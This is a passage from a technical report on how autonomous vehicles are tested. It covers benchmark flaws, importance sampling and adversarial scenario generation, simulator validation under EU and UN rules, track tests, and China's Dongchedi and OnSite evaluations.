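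Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also found faults in Bench2Drive itself. Its standard controller sometimes replaces the model's steering with steering towards the next point on the route. When they prevented this on a ten-route subset, the score of one well-known model, UniAD, fell from 53 to 20, while that of another, VAD, did not change. A car that ignored its sensors and drove towards each route point at a constant 5 m/s scored 49. The comfort score also favoured cars with the freezing robot problem, because it rose almost exactly in line with the time a car spent standing still (a correlation of 0.97 across eight models).

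Bench2Drive has one difficult situation per route, so it resembles a conventional scenario library more than a crowded street. Distelzweig and colleagues came closer to a crowded street by selecting 1,000 scenes for crossing paths, short times to collision and many road users within 40 metres. The planner PDM-Closed scored 92 on nuPlan's standard test but 24 on these scenes in IDM traffic. The best planner, a hybrid of rules and self-play, scored 48.

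### Secondary accidents, caution and courtesy

Three of the seven scenario families that DGITM proposes go beyond a conflict between two road users, so they suit crowded streets better. DGITM's lists of examples have no regulatory force.

Scenarios for **secondary accidents** cover responses that endanger a third road user. In one, the ego vehicle stops suddenly just before a pedestrian crossing and blocks other drivers' view of the people on it. In another, it overtakes a truck that has a cyclist in front of it. In a third, a crash throws a vehicle into another lane. Something similar happened just before the 2023 Cruise robotaxi crash, when a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path.

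Scenarios in the **caution** family don't need a threat. The ego vehicle might pass a bus while passengers get off, or a crowd whose flags and banners block its view. DGITM suggests designing these scenarios by starting with the scene, whereas collision scenarios start with what the two road users are doing. Caution scenarios test whether the ego vehicle slows down, so it must be free to choose its own speed.

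**Courtesy** includes letting a bus pull out, taking turns where two queues merge, and staying out of a junction when the exit is full. DGITM also lists slowing down at a puddle to avoid splashing people on the pavement.

The families can conflict. The courtesy list includes giving way to an elderly pedestrian away from a marked crossing, while the list of secondary accidents includes braking for a pedestrian who has given no sign of wanting to cross. Whether braking is right depends on how close the vehicle behind is and whether its driver can see the pedestrian, so a courtesy test needs traffic behind the ego vehicle. It also needs a pass mark, which DGITM does not provide. One option is to measure how hard the ego vehicle makes others brake and how long it holds them up. Both measures would be necessary, because a car that never moves would not make others brake hard but could still hold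 them up. China's OnSite competition already scores coordination with other traffic, according to *OVPD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

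## Generating rare scenarios and searching for failures

Recorded traffic contains few dangerous moments, so testers use software to generate more. Some testers want to estimate how often a vehicle would crash on real roads, which requires knowing how common each generated situation is there. Others look for any situation in which the vehicle crashes, so that engineers can fix the cause. They don't need to know how common each situation is, but their results can't give a crash rate. A vehicle that crashes in 80% of the scenarios from such a search might still be very safe in ordinary traffic.

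### Estimating a very small crash rate

Suppose one cut-in in a million ends in a crash. The simplest way to measure this is to simulate cut-ins in the proportions found in real traffic and count the crashes, which is called Monte Carlo sampling. For a crash probability p and n independent trials, the typical error, as a share of p, is

relative error = √((1 − p) / (n p)) ≈ 1 / √(n p).

Since n p is the expected number of crashes, a relative error of 10% takes about 100 crashes, and therefore 100 million trials.

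Smaller samples usually contain no crashes. The chance of seeing none in 100,000 trials is 90%. *Safe Start* (2026) points out that an estimate of zero doesn't show whether the risk is one in a million or one in a billion.

Importance sampling reduces the number of trials. The tester simulates dangerous situations more often than they really occur, then gives each result a weight to correct for this. If a situation x has probability p(x) in real traffic and q(x) in the test, its weight is

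W(x) = p(x) / q(x),

and the estimated crash rate is

(1/n) × [W(x₁) C(x₁) + … + W(xₙ) C(xₙ)],

where C is 1 if the vehicle crashed and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose all the crashes happen when a car cuts in extremely close. One cut-in in 100,000 is this close, and the vehicle crashes in a tenth of them, so the overall crash rate is one in a million cut-ins. The tester makes half of the simulated cut-ins extremely close. These are 50,000 times as common as in real traffic, so each has a weight of 1/50,000. About 5% of the tests end in a crash, and 5% of 1/50,000 is one in a million, the true rate. Estimating this rate with a relative error of 10% takes only about 1,900 tests, because these contain about 95 crashes.

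Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha used this method to test OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system from Comma AI, in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019). Their software treated OpenPilot as a black box and learned during the tests which situations to simulate more often.

### When the weights mislead

Importance sampling works well only if the tester knows roughly which scenarios are dangerous. Suppose the vehicle in the example has a second weakness. One cut-in in a thousand happens on a wet road at dusk, and the vehicle crashes in one of every thousand of those. This adds one crash per million cut-ins, so the true rate is two in a million.

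The 1,900 tests would include about one cut-in on a wet road at dusk, and the vehicle would almost certainly not crash in it. The tester would then report a crash rate of one in a million with an apparent error of 10%, when the true rate is twice that. In about one of every thousand repetitions of the whole experiment, the vehicle would crash in that test, which has a weight of 2, and the estimate would jump to about one in a thousand. The method is unbiased, so the estimates average out to the true rate, but nearly all of them are too low. If the tester had left out wet roads, the average would be wrong too.

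Long drives are also difficult because the weight of a drive is the product of the weights of every decision the other road users make. If each of 100 decisions multiplies the weight by either 0.9 or 1.1, the result can be anywhere from 0.00003 to 14,000, so a few drives may dominate the estimate. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, found that existing methods do not scale to such long sequences. Their sampler chooses each disturbance according to the current situation, and it gave more accurate estimates on four test systems. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* notes that importance sampling may not settle on an accurate value when the number of tests is strictly limited, as on a test track.

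The weights also depend on p(x), the exposure in real traffic. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes simulated traffic that reproduces the rates, types and severity of real crashes, which makes it a better basis for the weights than traffic that only looks normal. The paper also warns that people may drive differently around autonomous vehicles. If drivers cut in extremely close twice as often in front of a robotaxi, the first crash rate in the example doubles, and running more simulated tests would not reveal this.

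### Dense reinforcement learning

For several years, the best-known work on this problem came from the University of Michigan. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) had the simulated vehicles drive normally nearly all the time and trained them to choose when to make a dangerous move and which one to make. Keeping these moves rare also keeps the weights from becoming extreme, because each normal decision multiplies the weight by 1.

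In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. It learns poorly here because crashes are so rare that nearly all of its experience contains no useful information. Feng, Sun and colleagues made the learning more efficient by using only the safety-critical data (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). They removed the moments that could not soon lead to a crash and joined the remaining ones together.

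The first test of the method was a simpler task, in which the program only had to make the vehicle under test crash. The method removed 80.5% of the simulated drives completely and 99.3% of all time steps from the training data. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which used all the data, made no progress, while the dense version learned to cause crashes, including one in which three cars boxed the vehicle in.

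For crash-rate estimation, the table shows how many tests each method needed to get within 30% of the true rate, with 90% confidence.

| Test | Plain sampling | Dense reinforcement learning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
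| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the tracks, a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware reacted to virtual traffic. The plain-sampling figures for the tracks must be calculations, since no car could drive that many tests. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reported a 99.99% reduction in test miles, a factor of 10,000, which lies between the simulation and track results.

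An error of 30% is too large to reliably distinguish a vehicle from one that crashes 20% more often. Feng and colleagues also mainly varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road, so the estimates do not cover weather or roadworks.

One variant of the method trained its sampler on drives that the sampler itself had produced. The number of crashes rose during training, so the variant seemed to be working, but it then underestimated the vehicle's crash rate. The researchers could detect the error because they had also estimated the rate from 234 million simulated tests with plain sampling. A developer who uses importance sampling to avoid running that many tests would not have this estimate for comparison.

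Later work has tried to fit the sampler to the vehicle. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) adjusts the simulated traffic to the particular vehicle under test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) builds importance sampling into a driving test for autonomous vehicles. Its software scores each possible move by another vehicle as

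criticality = how often drivers make the move × how likely it is to cause a crash.

A swerve that one driver in 10,000 makes, with a 20% chance of a crash, scores 200 times as high as a gentle lane change that one driver in 100 makes, with a crash chance of one in 100,000. The software estimates the chance of a crash by simulating a human driver in place of the vehicle under test, so one test can serve many vehicles. However, the score will be low for any move that people handle easily but a particular automated driving system does not, so the test may contain too few examples of that vehicle's weaknesses.

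### Adaptive stress testing

A tester who only wants to find failures can do without weights. Adaptive stress testing is one of the older methods, and it looks for the most likely way for a vehicle to fail:

1. The search software picks small disturbances for the next moment, such as a change in a pedestrian's direction or an error in a measured position.
2. The simulator applies them, moves everything forward by one step and lets the vehicle react.
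3. The software scores the disturbances by the logarithm of their probability, so unlikely ones cost more.
4. If the drive ends without a crash, the software subtracts a large penalty, which grows with the distance by which the vehicle avoided one.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the choices, and the process starts again.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable crash gets the best total score. For example, a crash that needs a single disturbance with a probability of one in 1,000 scores better than a crash that needs ten disturbances with a probability of 0.3 each, because the ten together have a probability of about one in 170,000.

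*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the first use of adaptive stress testing on a commercial planner, from an autonomous truck. The study also used diffusion-based failure sampling, in which a generative model learns to produce disturbances that lead to failures. Both methods found failures where plain sampling found none. Earlier demonstrations had used much simpler driving programs, such as the Intelligent Driver Model.

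A successful search can produce many similar crashes. The truck researchers therefore used principal component analysis, a statistical method that reduces many sequences to a few typical patterns, which they call "eigenfailures". The analysis also shows when the disturbances mattered most, so engineers know where to look first.

A vehicle may still have failures even if a search finds none. In their survey *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation*, Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues (2023) note that search methods are not guaranteed to find the most critical scenario. They also describe experiments on machine-learned perception in which Mori and colleagues tested values at fixed intervals and interpolated the results between them. Smaller intervals reduced the error, but only down to a certain size, because isolated failures lay between the tested values. This supports Neurohr and colleagues' doubts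 about the assumption that similar scenarios produce similar results.

### Adversarial trajectory optimisation

Another way to find failures is to start with a complete scenario and make it more dangerous. Software calculates how a small shift in each point of another vehicle's path would change a measure of danger. It moves the points slightly in the direction that increases the danger, corrects any movement that no real car could make, and repeats the process.

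Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, combined this with a language model. The model first adds one threat, such as a pedestrian behind a parked truck, to a harmless scene. It draws on traffic rules, driving-test questions and crash types from the NHTSA typology. The software then adds ten ordinary vehicles, picks the four whose movements are most relevant to the ego vehicle and the threat, and optimises 60% of each one's path. It favours positions close to the ego vehicle and positions that block its view of the threat, and it penalises jerky movement.

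Three driving programs trained by reinforcement learning crashed in 82% of the resulting scenarios on average. This was a reported 32 percentage points above the average of five older generators, but only 7 points above the best of them, which reached 75%. When the software changed the paths of six vehicles instead of four, the crash rate fell to 78%, possibly because the confusion made the ego vehicle more cautious.

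Liu and colleagues also recreated two of the scenarios on a closed road with a real autonomous vehicle, which they do not name for commercial reasons. They ran each scenario 15 times and limited the vehicle's speed for safety. When a pedestrian came out from behind an obstacle, the vehicle reacted too late in 11 of the 15 runs. In a left turn with an accelerating scooter, it failed to change its path in 9 of the 15.

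These results are evidence that at least one vehicle had a serious problem with hidden pedestrians. But the pedestrian test had so few runs that the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 92%, and the results can't be applied to other vehicles. A late reaction is also hard to interpret without the vehicle's speed and the reaction window because, as the previous sections showed, some hidden pedestrians come into view too late for any vehicle to stop. The trials are also weak evidence for the generator, because every ordinary catalogue already includes a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle.

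### Guided diffusion

Optimised paths can look artificial, so many newer generators use a diffusion model of traffic. Developers add random noise to recorded movements and train the model to remove it. To create new traffic, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time until plausible paths remain. In guided diffusion, the software also nudges the paths towards a goal after each step, such as having one car end up close in front of the ego vehicle.

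Most scenarios need several goals, and the tester must decide how much weight to give each. For example, the attacker (the road user that creates the danger) should cut in close, but the ego vehicle should avoid a crash. If the software optimizes for both goals at once, it can prevent the crash by moving the attacker away or by making the ego vehicle brake before the attack begins. Weights that work for cut-ins may also fail for braking, so each new kind of scenario needs more tuning.

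In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues counted a scenario as valid if the attack took place as intended, the ego vehicle could avoid it, and the attacker stayed on the road without hitting anyone else. CTG++, a published guided generator, produced a valid scenario in 1 of 100 attempts at a cut-in and 27 of 100 attempts at a braking lead vehicle. In all of its outputs, the ego vehicle reacted before the attack had begun.

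### Specifications drafted by a language model

Zeng and colleagues separate the attack from the response. For a lead vehicle that brakes suddenly, their method works as follows:

1. **Draft.** A language model turns a description into signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on measured quantities over time. One condition is that the lead vehicle brakes harder than 3.5 m/s² for one second, starting between 0.8 and 2 seconds into the scenario. Each condition also names the one road user whose movement the software may change to satisfy it.
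2. **Check.** A program looks for mistakes, such as an ego vehicle that responds to an attack it could not yet detect. It returns any errors to the language model, which has up to three attempts to correct them.
3. **Attack.** The software starts with ordinary traffic from a diffusion model or a planner. It finds the smallest change to the lead vehicle's movement that would cause a crash if the ego vehicle did not react.
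4. **Response.** The attack is now fixed. The ego vehicle drives on unchanged until 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes observable, and the software then finds the smallest response that avoids the crash.
5. **Verdict.** A monitor compares the finished scenario with every condition and accepts or rejects it.

In 400 attempts to generate cut-ins and braking lead vehicles, 71% of the results were valid, compared with 57% for the best competing method, which used hand-tuned weights. The overall gain was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 18), but it differed between the two datasets, with 21 points on CommonRoad and only 6 on nuScenes.

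The method succeeds mainly because it separates the roles. When the researchers let each condition move both vehicles, the valid share fell from 71% to 1%, mostly because the software moved the attacker away. Solving the attack and the response together lowered the valid share only to 66%, but in 41% of the resulting cut-ins, the attacker collided with the path of an ego vehicle that had not yet reacted, although the specification required only an unsafe gap.

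Independent checks confirmed 203 of the 204 scenarios the monitor accepted, so its acceptances are reliable. It is also strict, rejecting 81 scenarios that those checks would have passed.

Coverage is much weaker. Of the 37 NHTSA pre-crash types, the public recordings contain suitable road users and maps for 16. The method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of these, which together account for 46.9% of crashes. But only 38 of the 304 attempts succeeded, and four of the 11 types had only one success. All 24 attempts to generate two vehicles crossing at a junction without traffic lights failed. In many failed attempts, the language model had confined a crossing or turning vehicle to the ego vehicle's road, which made the attack impossible. The method can therefore produce examples of many crash types, but it cannot yet produce enough of them to fill a scenario library.

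It is also unclear how much the formal language helps the language model. Six models produced 152 valid scenarios in 698 attempts when they wrote specifications, compared with 100 when they wrote ordinary program code. In the comparison the researchers fixed in advance, the advantage of specifications was 4 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to +14.

A valid scenario can still be very easy. Because the software makes the smallest change that meets the conditions, half of the valid braking scenarios on nuScenes required the ego vehicle to brake at 0.5 m/s² or less. Zeng and colleagues added a condition on difficulty, which raised the median required braking to 2.0 m/s² and lowered the share of valid scenarios from 73% to 64%. Flow Planner, a learned planner, failed in 42% of the harder scenarios, compared with 13% of the easier versions. Testers should therefore report how difficult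 their generated scenarios are as well as how many they have.

### World models that generate sensor data

The generators described so far produce movements on a map. An end-to-end ADS needs camera images or lidar readings, which a generative world model can supply. Such a model learns from recorded drives to predict what the sensors would detect next. If its predictions also depend on what the ego vehicle does, the model can be used for closed-loop testing.

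*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces the development of generative driving models up to autumn 2025. GAIA-1, from 2023, produces realistic driving video from text or sensor inputs. UMGen, from 2025, generates the ego vehicle's motion, the map and the other road users step by step in a single model. Unlike earlier systems that produced only one kind of data, Genesis, also from 2025, generates both video and lidar readings from a shared internal representation, so a car in the image should also appear in the lidar data.

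World models could greatly increase the variety of tests, since a tester could ask for a mattress on the road or a flooded street without finding a recording of one. Zhou and colleagues describe the evidence for closed-loop testing as early and found no standard measures for comparing generators. A video can also look convincing even though a car in it moves in a physically impossible way.

### Are the attacks realistic and avoidable?

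The main objection to all these generators is that a vehicle may fail only because the scenario was unrealistic or because no driver could have avoided the crash. Fixing such failures would waste effort and could make the vehicle needlessly cautious.

Realism is the harder of the two to check. Zeng and colleagues compared their attackers' accelerations with those in the recordings. On nuScenes, the average difference was 0.89 m/s², compared with 0.15 m/s² between two random halves of the recorded traffic. Some difference is unavoidable because an attack is not typical driving, but this measure cannot distinguish a rare manoeuvre from one that no driver would make.

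Liu and colleagues asked 30 licensed drivers to rate 40 videos of their generated scenarios, and the average plausibility score was 4.8 out of 5. The videos included no real near misses or deliberately absurd scenes, so there are no scores to compare this with. People can also find a scene believable without knowing how often it happens.

Real crashes provide a better reference for generating scenarios. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) argues that existing generators distort how people behave, how vehicles move and which kinds of crash are common. Its system, CrashSim, finds real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users. This should exclude many absurd attacks, but detailed crash records are scarce and contain few examples of how people behave around driverless cars.

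Avoidability is easier to test. The fourth step of Zeng's method finds a response that avoids the collision, but the software knows the attacker's future movements when it searches for one. The researchers also tried a simple response without that knowledge, in which the ego vehicle brakes in its lane once its reaction time has passed. This avoided a collision in all 284 valid scenarios, not counting those in which another vehicle hit the ego vehicle from behind, and never required braking harder than 2.0 m/s². OnCue's search for safe manoeuvres similarly tests whether collisions with hidden road users are avoidable.

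In its basic form, adaptive stress testing tends to find crashes that the vehicle could not have prevented. The 2019 paper on reward augmentation added rules about responsibility to the score so that the search favours crashes in which the vehicle responded improperly.

Unrealistic attacks matter less for estimating crash rates than for finding failures. If the exposure figures are right, an attack that almost never happens has a weight close to zero and hardly affects the estimate. A search for failures has no such weighting, so engineers have to decide which failures are worth fixing. The two approaches can be combined. In the OpenPilot evaluation, Norden and colleagues used importance sampling both to find failures and to rank them.

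## Running the tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads

Testers can run the same concrete scenario on recorded data, in simulation, on a test track or on a public road. They can also put a real vehicle among simulated traffic. The table shows which parts are real in each case.

| Method | Other road users | Sensor data | Ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Recorded | Recorded, or none | Software only |
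| Planning simulation | Simulated | None, as the software receives positions directly | Simulated |
| Full sensor simulation | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| Test track | Dummies and soft targets | Real | Real |
| Mixed test | Mostly simulated | Real, with virtual road users added | Real |
| Public road | Real | Real | Real |

In the earlier calculations, a child walks out at 5 km/h in front of a parked car while the ego vehicle passes 1 metre from the parked cars at 40 km/h. The child comes into view when the ego vehicle is 16.2 metres from the child's path. Braking at 8 m/s², the vehicle needs 7.7 metres to stop, so it avoids the child if it starts braking within about 0.76 seconds of the child coming into view.

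### Log replay

In log replay, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. The test is realistic as long as the ego vehicle stays close to the path and speed of the car that made the recording, but the results are meaningless once it deviates further.

Suppose that in the recording the child came to the edge of the parked cars and waited, and the recording car drove past at 40 km/h with another car 20 metres behind it. The software under test is more careful than the recorded driver, so it brakes at 5 m/s² and stops after 2.2 seconds. The car behind replays its recorded motion at 40 km/h and hits it 0.7 seconds later, while the child is still waiting. A real driver in that car who braked equally hard one second after the software did would have stopped with about 9 metres to spare. Software that ignored the child would have stayed on the recorded path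 and passed the test.

Another problem is that recorded sensor data do not change when the ego vehicle leaves its recorded path. If the vehicle moves one metre away from the parked cars, the child should come into view 0.7 seconds earlier, but the camera images still show the view from the recorded position, so the benefit of the manoeuvre does not appear in the replay.

Many researchers avoid these problems by using open-loop tests, in which the software plans a path but does not drive, and the tester measures how far the plan is from what the recorded driver did. Zhang and colleagues note that such errors correlate only weakly with the safety risks that appear once the software is in control. Suppose the recorded driver braked half a second after the child became visible and stopped 2.9 metres short of the child's path. In one plan, the car brakes half a second earlier than the driver did,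 and in another, half a second later. Both plans end 5.6 metres from the recorded stopping point, so they have the same final error, but in the later-braking plan the car would hit the child at 23 km/h.

Log replay is much better for testing perception. Until the ego vehicle would have acted differently, the images are exactly what its cameras would have recorded, so engineers can measure how soon each new software version detects the child.

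### Simulating the planner or the whole vehicle

In a planning simulation, the software receives a list of road users with their positions and speeds, and the simulator moves the ego vehicle according to the software's decisions. Testers can cheaply run thousands of versions of the child scenario. Because the software sets the ego vehicle's speed, they can check whether the vehicle slows down beside the parked cars.

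The simulator has to withhold the child's position from the planner until the child becomes visible, or the planner may brake for someone no sensor could have detected. It also needs a realistic detection delay. If the simulated vehicle starts braking 0.3 seconds after the child becomes visible, it stops 5 metres short of the child's path. If the real perception software needs 0.6 seconds longer, the real vehicle hits the child at about 18 km/h. A simulation that tests only the planner cannot reveal this difference, because the planner is the same in both cases.

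A full sensor simulation generates camera images and lidar and radar readings, and the vehicle's software has to find the child in them. This tests the whole chain, but the software may detect a computer-generated child sooner or later than a real one. An engineer who finds a crash therefore has to work out whether the vehicle or the simulator caused it.

In *Simulation Verification & Validation*, a University of Warwick report, Zhang divides the validation of a simulator into moving and static elements. Moving elements are validated at four levels: the general flow of traffic, the vehicle, its subsystems and its sensors. Comparing simulated and real trajectories may be enough for traffic and vehicles, while the sensor level may require checks on how realistic the images are. For static elements, Zhang proposes comparing lidar scans of a real place with its virtual copy. Small errors in the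 copy can matter. If the virtual parked cars are 20 centimetres too close to the ego vehicle's path, the reaction window shrinks by 0.14 seconds.

### Comparing simulated and real runs

The direct way to check a simulator is to run a scenario on a track, record it, and simulate the same run. Wagner did this with real test drives in *Efficient Scenario-Based Assessment of Automated Driving Systems through Virtual Testing*, a BMW-funded doctoral thesis from Munich, and compared the vehicle's reaction times with those in the simulation. If the two agree, testers can make small changes to the simulated scenario, 500 of them in one of Wagner's examples, and have some reason to trust the results. The agreement is evidence only for scenarios close to the real run.

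A simulation can match the outcome of a real test and still be inaccurate, because two errors may cancel out. For example, the real vehicle might start braking after 0.5 seconds and brake at 8 m/s², while the simulated one reacts too quickly, after 0.2 seconds, but brakes too weakly, at 5.6 m/s².

| Speed | Distance the real vehicle needs to stop | Distance the simulated vehicle needs |
|---|---|---|
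| 20 km/h | 4.7 m | 3.9 m |
| 40 km/h | 13.3 m | 13.2 m |
| 60 km/h | 25.7 m | 28.1 m |

A tester who compared only the 40 km/h runs would approve this simulator, even though it would make the vehicle look safer than it is at 20 km/h and more dangerous than it is at 60 km/h. Also comparing when the vehicle brakes and how quickly it decelerates would reveal both errors at once.

### What European and UN rules require of a simulator

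The European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles lets manufacturers use simulation as evidence for approval, but not as the only evidence. The approval authority must also run or witness a minimum set of physical tests that fit the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). In one test, a pedestrian target crosses the lane at 5 km/h; this test is also run with other objects present, such as a ball or a shopping bag. Another test checks for needless reactions by requiring that the vehicle brake no harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch.

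The manufacturer has to show that its simulation is credible. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, give voluntary guidance on how to do this, with four parts:

- **Management** covers version control, the origin of the input data, the expertise needed to run the tools and their known limits.
- **Analysis** describes the simulation tools and the models in them.
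- **Verification** checks that the tools meet their own specifications, for instance that a vehicle braking at 8 m/s² from 40 km/h stops after 7.7 metres.
- **Validation** checks how accurately they represent the real world for the intended use, for instance whether the real vehicle achieves 8 m/s².

The guidance rates management on a scale borrowed from NASA, from 0 for no or insufficient evidence to 4. Informal documentation is rated 1 and formally approved documentation 2. The manufacturer also submits a handbook that describes each simulation and its inputs, outputs and interpretation.

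Ciuffo and colleagues consider validation necessary but not sufficient, because its scope is limited and real data for comparison are hard to get. They also think it is practically impossible to set accuracy thresholds that suit every kind of simulation. This is reasonable, since an error of half a metre may not matter in a test of route planning but may change the result of the child scenario. The authority therefore has to judge case by case how much error is acceptable, and a well-documented simulator can still be inaccurate.

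The UN rules of June 2026 similarly require test environments to meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft applied this requirement to track and road tests as well as to simulation. Two weeks before the vote, the European Commission proposed requiring manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. The UN regulation on driver-assistance systems has its own annex on credibility.

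Work has also begun on letting virtual tests replace physical ones in other UN regulations. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a workshop on this left several questions open, including how to define levels of credibility, what qualifications assessors need, and how large a safety margin the simulator's uncertainty requires. In the child scenario, if the simulator's stopping distances can be wrong by 3 metres, the simulated vehicle might have to stop 3 metres short of the child's path.

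### Dummies on a test track

On a track, the sensors, software, brakes and tyres are real, and only the other road users are artificial. Engineers mount a foam dummy or a soft copy of a car on a low motorised platform, which the test vehicle can hit or drive over without serious damage. The European regulation requires these targets to have the characteristics relevant to the vehicle's sensors.

The platform starts when the ego vehicle reaches a set point, and the choice of trigger affects the result. If the child dummy comes into view when the vehicle is 16.2 metres away, a vehicle doing 40 km/h has to brake. One that has already slowed to 20 km/h takes 2.9 seconds to cover that distance, and by then the dummy has cleared its path. It is fair that a cautious vehicle avoids the conflict, but engineers who want to test emergency braking at 20 km/h have to start the dummy later. Timing errors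 also matter, because a vehicle at 40 km/h covers 1.1 metres in a tenth of a second. After each run, engineers therefore need to check that the intended encounter took place before they decide whether the vehicle passed.

Test organisations fix the conditions so that runs are comparable. The *IVASA Test Protocol for Basic Driving* (2026) from ASEAN NCAP, the Southeast Asian car-safety programme, specifies a dry, flat surface with a gradient below 1%, a peak friction coefficient of at least 0.7, a road at least 500 metres long and nothing nearby that could disturb the sensors. These conditions also make the test easier than driving on many real streets. A vehicle that starts braking after half a second stops for the child on a dry track, but hits the child at about 15 km/h on a wet road where it can brake at only 5 m/s².

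Track tests take so long to prepare that testers seldom repeat one often enough to estimate a failure rate. By the formula for driving without a death, a vehicle that passes three runs out of three could still fail up to 63% of the time, at 95% confidence. Ten passes out of ten lower that limit to 26%, and it takes 59 to reach 5%. These figures apply to one concrete scenario repeated under the same conditions. Passing all 15 runs in the closed-road study of a hidden pedestrian would still leave a failure rate of up to 18% possible.

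### The Dongchedi test of 36 cars

In July 2025, the Chinese car website Dongchedi published one of the largest physical tests of this kind. All the cars had Level 2 driver-assistance systems rather than an ADS. On the day the highway video came out, a senior Chinese traffic police official said that every "intelligent driving" system on sale in China was driver assistance, according to *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (Luo, 2025).

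Dongchedi closed public roads for its tests instead of using a track, because features that follow a route cannot be switched on without one (Electrek, *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands*). The counts come from ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025).

| | Highway | City |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 36 | 26 |
| Scenarios | A cut-out that reveals a stopped car; roadworks; roadworks with a parked truck at night; an unlit crashed car at night; an aggressive merge; a wild boar | A car hidden at a roundabout entrance; merging through a line of cars; children running out; a broken-down car; a U-turn; a car turning across; a car reversing out; a scooter changing lanes; a left turn with a scooter and a pedestrian |
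| Runs | 183 | 233 |
| Passes | 44 (24%) | 103 (44%) |

In the scenario closest to the hidden child, two scooters stopped to let four children cross, and the children ran out in front of the car. Fifteen of the 26 cars stopped in time and 11 hit the child dummies. Some of the 15 had slowed down before the children ran out. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) noted that many systems on the highway swerved before braking, even with other vehicles beside them. Only a Tesla Model X avoided the boar.

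Bloggers and other critics objected that Dongchedi had varied the speed and following distance from model to model, that some conditions were too extreme, and that people had interfered with some runs or blocked sensors. Dongchedi replied that the conditions were standardised. The carmakers mostly did not criticise the method. Huawei's car alliance declined to comment, while an executive at Voyah, whose cars were not included, said the test had exposed technical problems common to the whole industry.

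A clearer weakness is that each car had only one attempt at each scenario. Tesla's Model 3 and Model X both passed five of the six highway scenarios but failed different ones. If all 26 cars in the city test had been equally good, with a 44% chance of passing each run, about one would have passed at least seven of the nine scenarios by luck. At least three did, so some of the differences between cars are probably real, but the exact ranking means little. Dongchedi also dropped weaker cars from some of the harder highway tests, including the merge, so the cars included in the 24% average did not all run the same tests.

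The pass rates are good evidence that drivers should not rely on these systems in such situations. The rates do not apply to robotaxis, which have different sensors and software. They also do not show how often the tested cars would crash, because an attentive driver might have intervened.

### A real vehicle in virtual traffic

A mixed test puts a real vehicle on an empty proving ground and surrounds it with simulated road users. The vehicle can meet a dangerous scooter or an ambulance without risk to a rider or crew. The Michigan team used this method for its crash-rate estimates, and China's OnSite challenge has used it to test many vehicles' software at once. Tongji University and the Chinese transport ministry organised the 2025 contest. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues published data from 20 teams, each of which drove through 15 consecutive scenarios in a single run of about 10 minutes.

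A traffic simulator moves the virtual road users and sends their positions to the real vehicle's computer, which combines them with what the vehicle's sensors detect. The simulator also receives data on the vehicle's movements, so the virtual traffic can react to them.

| Category | Scenarios | Share passed |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | A pedestrian stepping out; a stalled vehicle revealed by a lane change; an ambulance running a red light; a lead vehicle braking hard; an e-scooter cutting in; a car cutting in; roadworks missing from the map | 91% of 140 |
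| Traffic efficiency | A roundabout; merging from a ramp; cyclists and scooters spilling into the car lane; a junction without traffic lights | 93% of 80 |
| Traffic rules | A blocked right-turn lane; a queue beyond a junction; a changing right-turn signal; finding a legal place to park | 83% of 80 |

The teams did worst on traffic rules, which conventional collision scenarios hardly test. Their pass rates in emergencies were high, but the organisers had already selected these teams in an online round. The software receives the virtual pedestrian as data, so the scenario tests the decision to brake and the braking, but not whether a camera would have detected a real child.

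The method adds a real vehicle's delays to simulation. The software must send commands at least ten times a second, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a real vehicle exposes unsteady commands and accumulated delays that a simulator can hide. For example, a simulator can pause while slow software finishes its calculation.

The score for each scenario is

S = √E × (0.5 × safety + 0.3 × comfort + 0.1 × rules + 0.1 × coordination),

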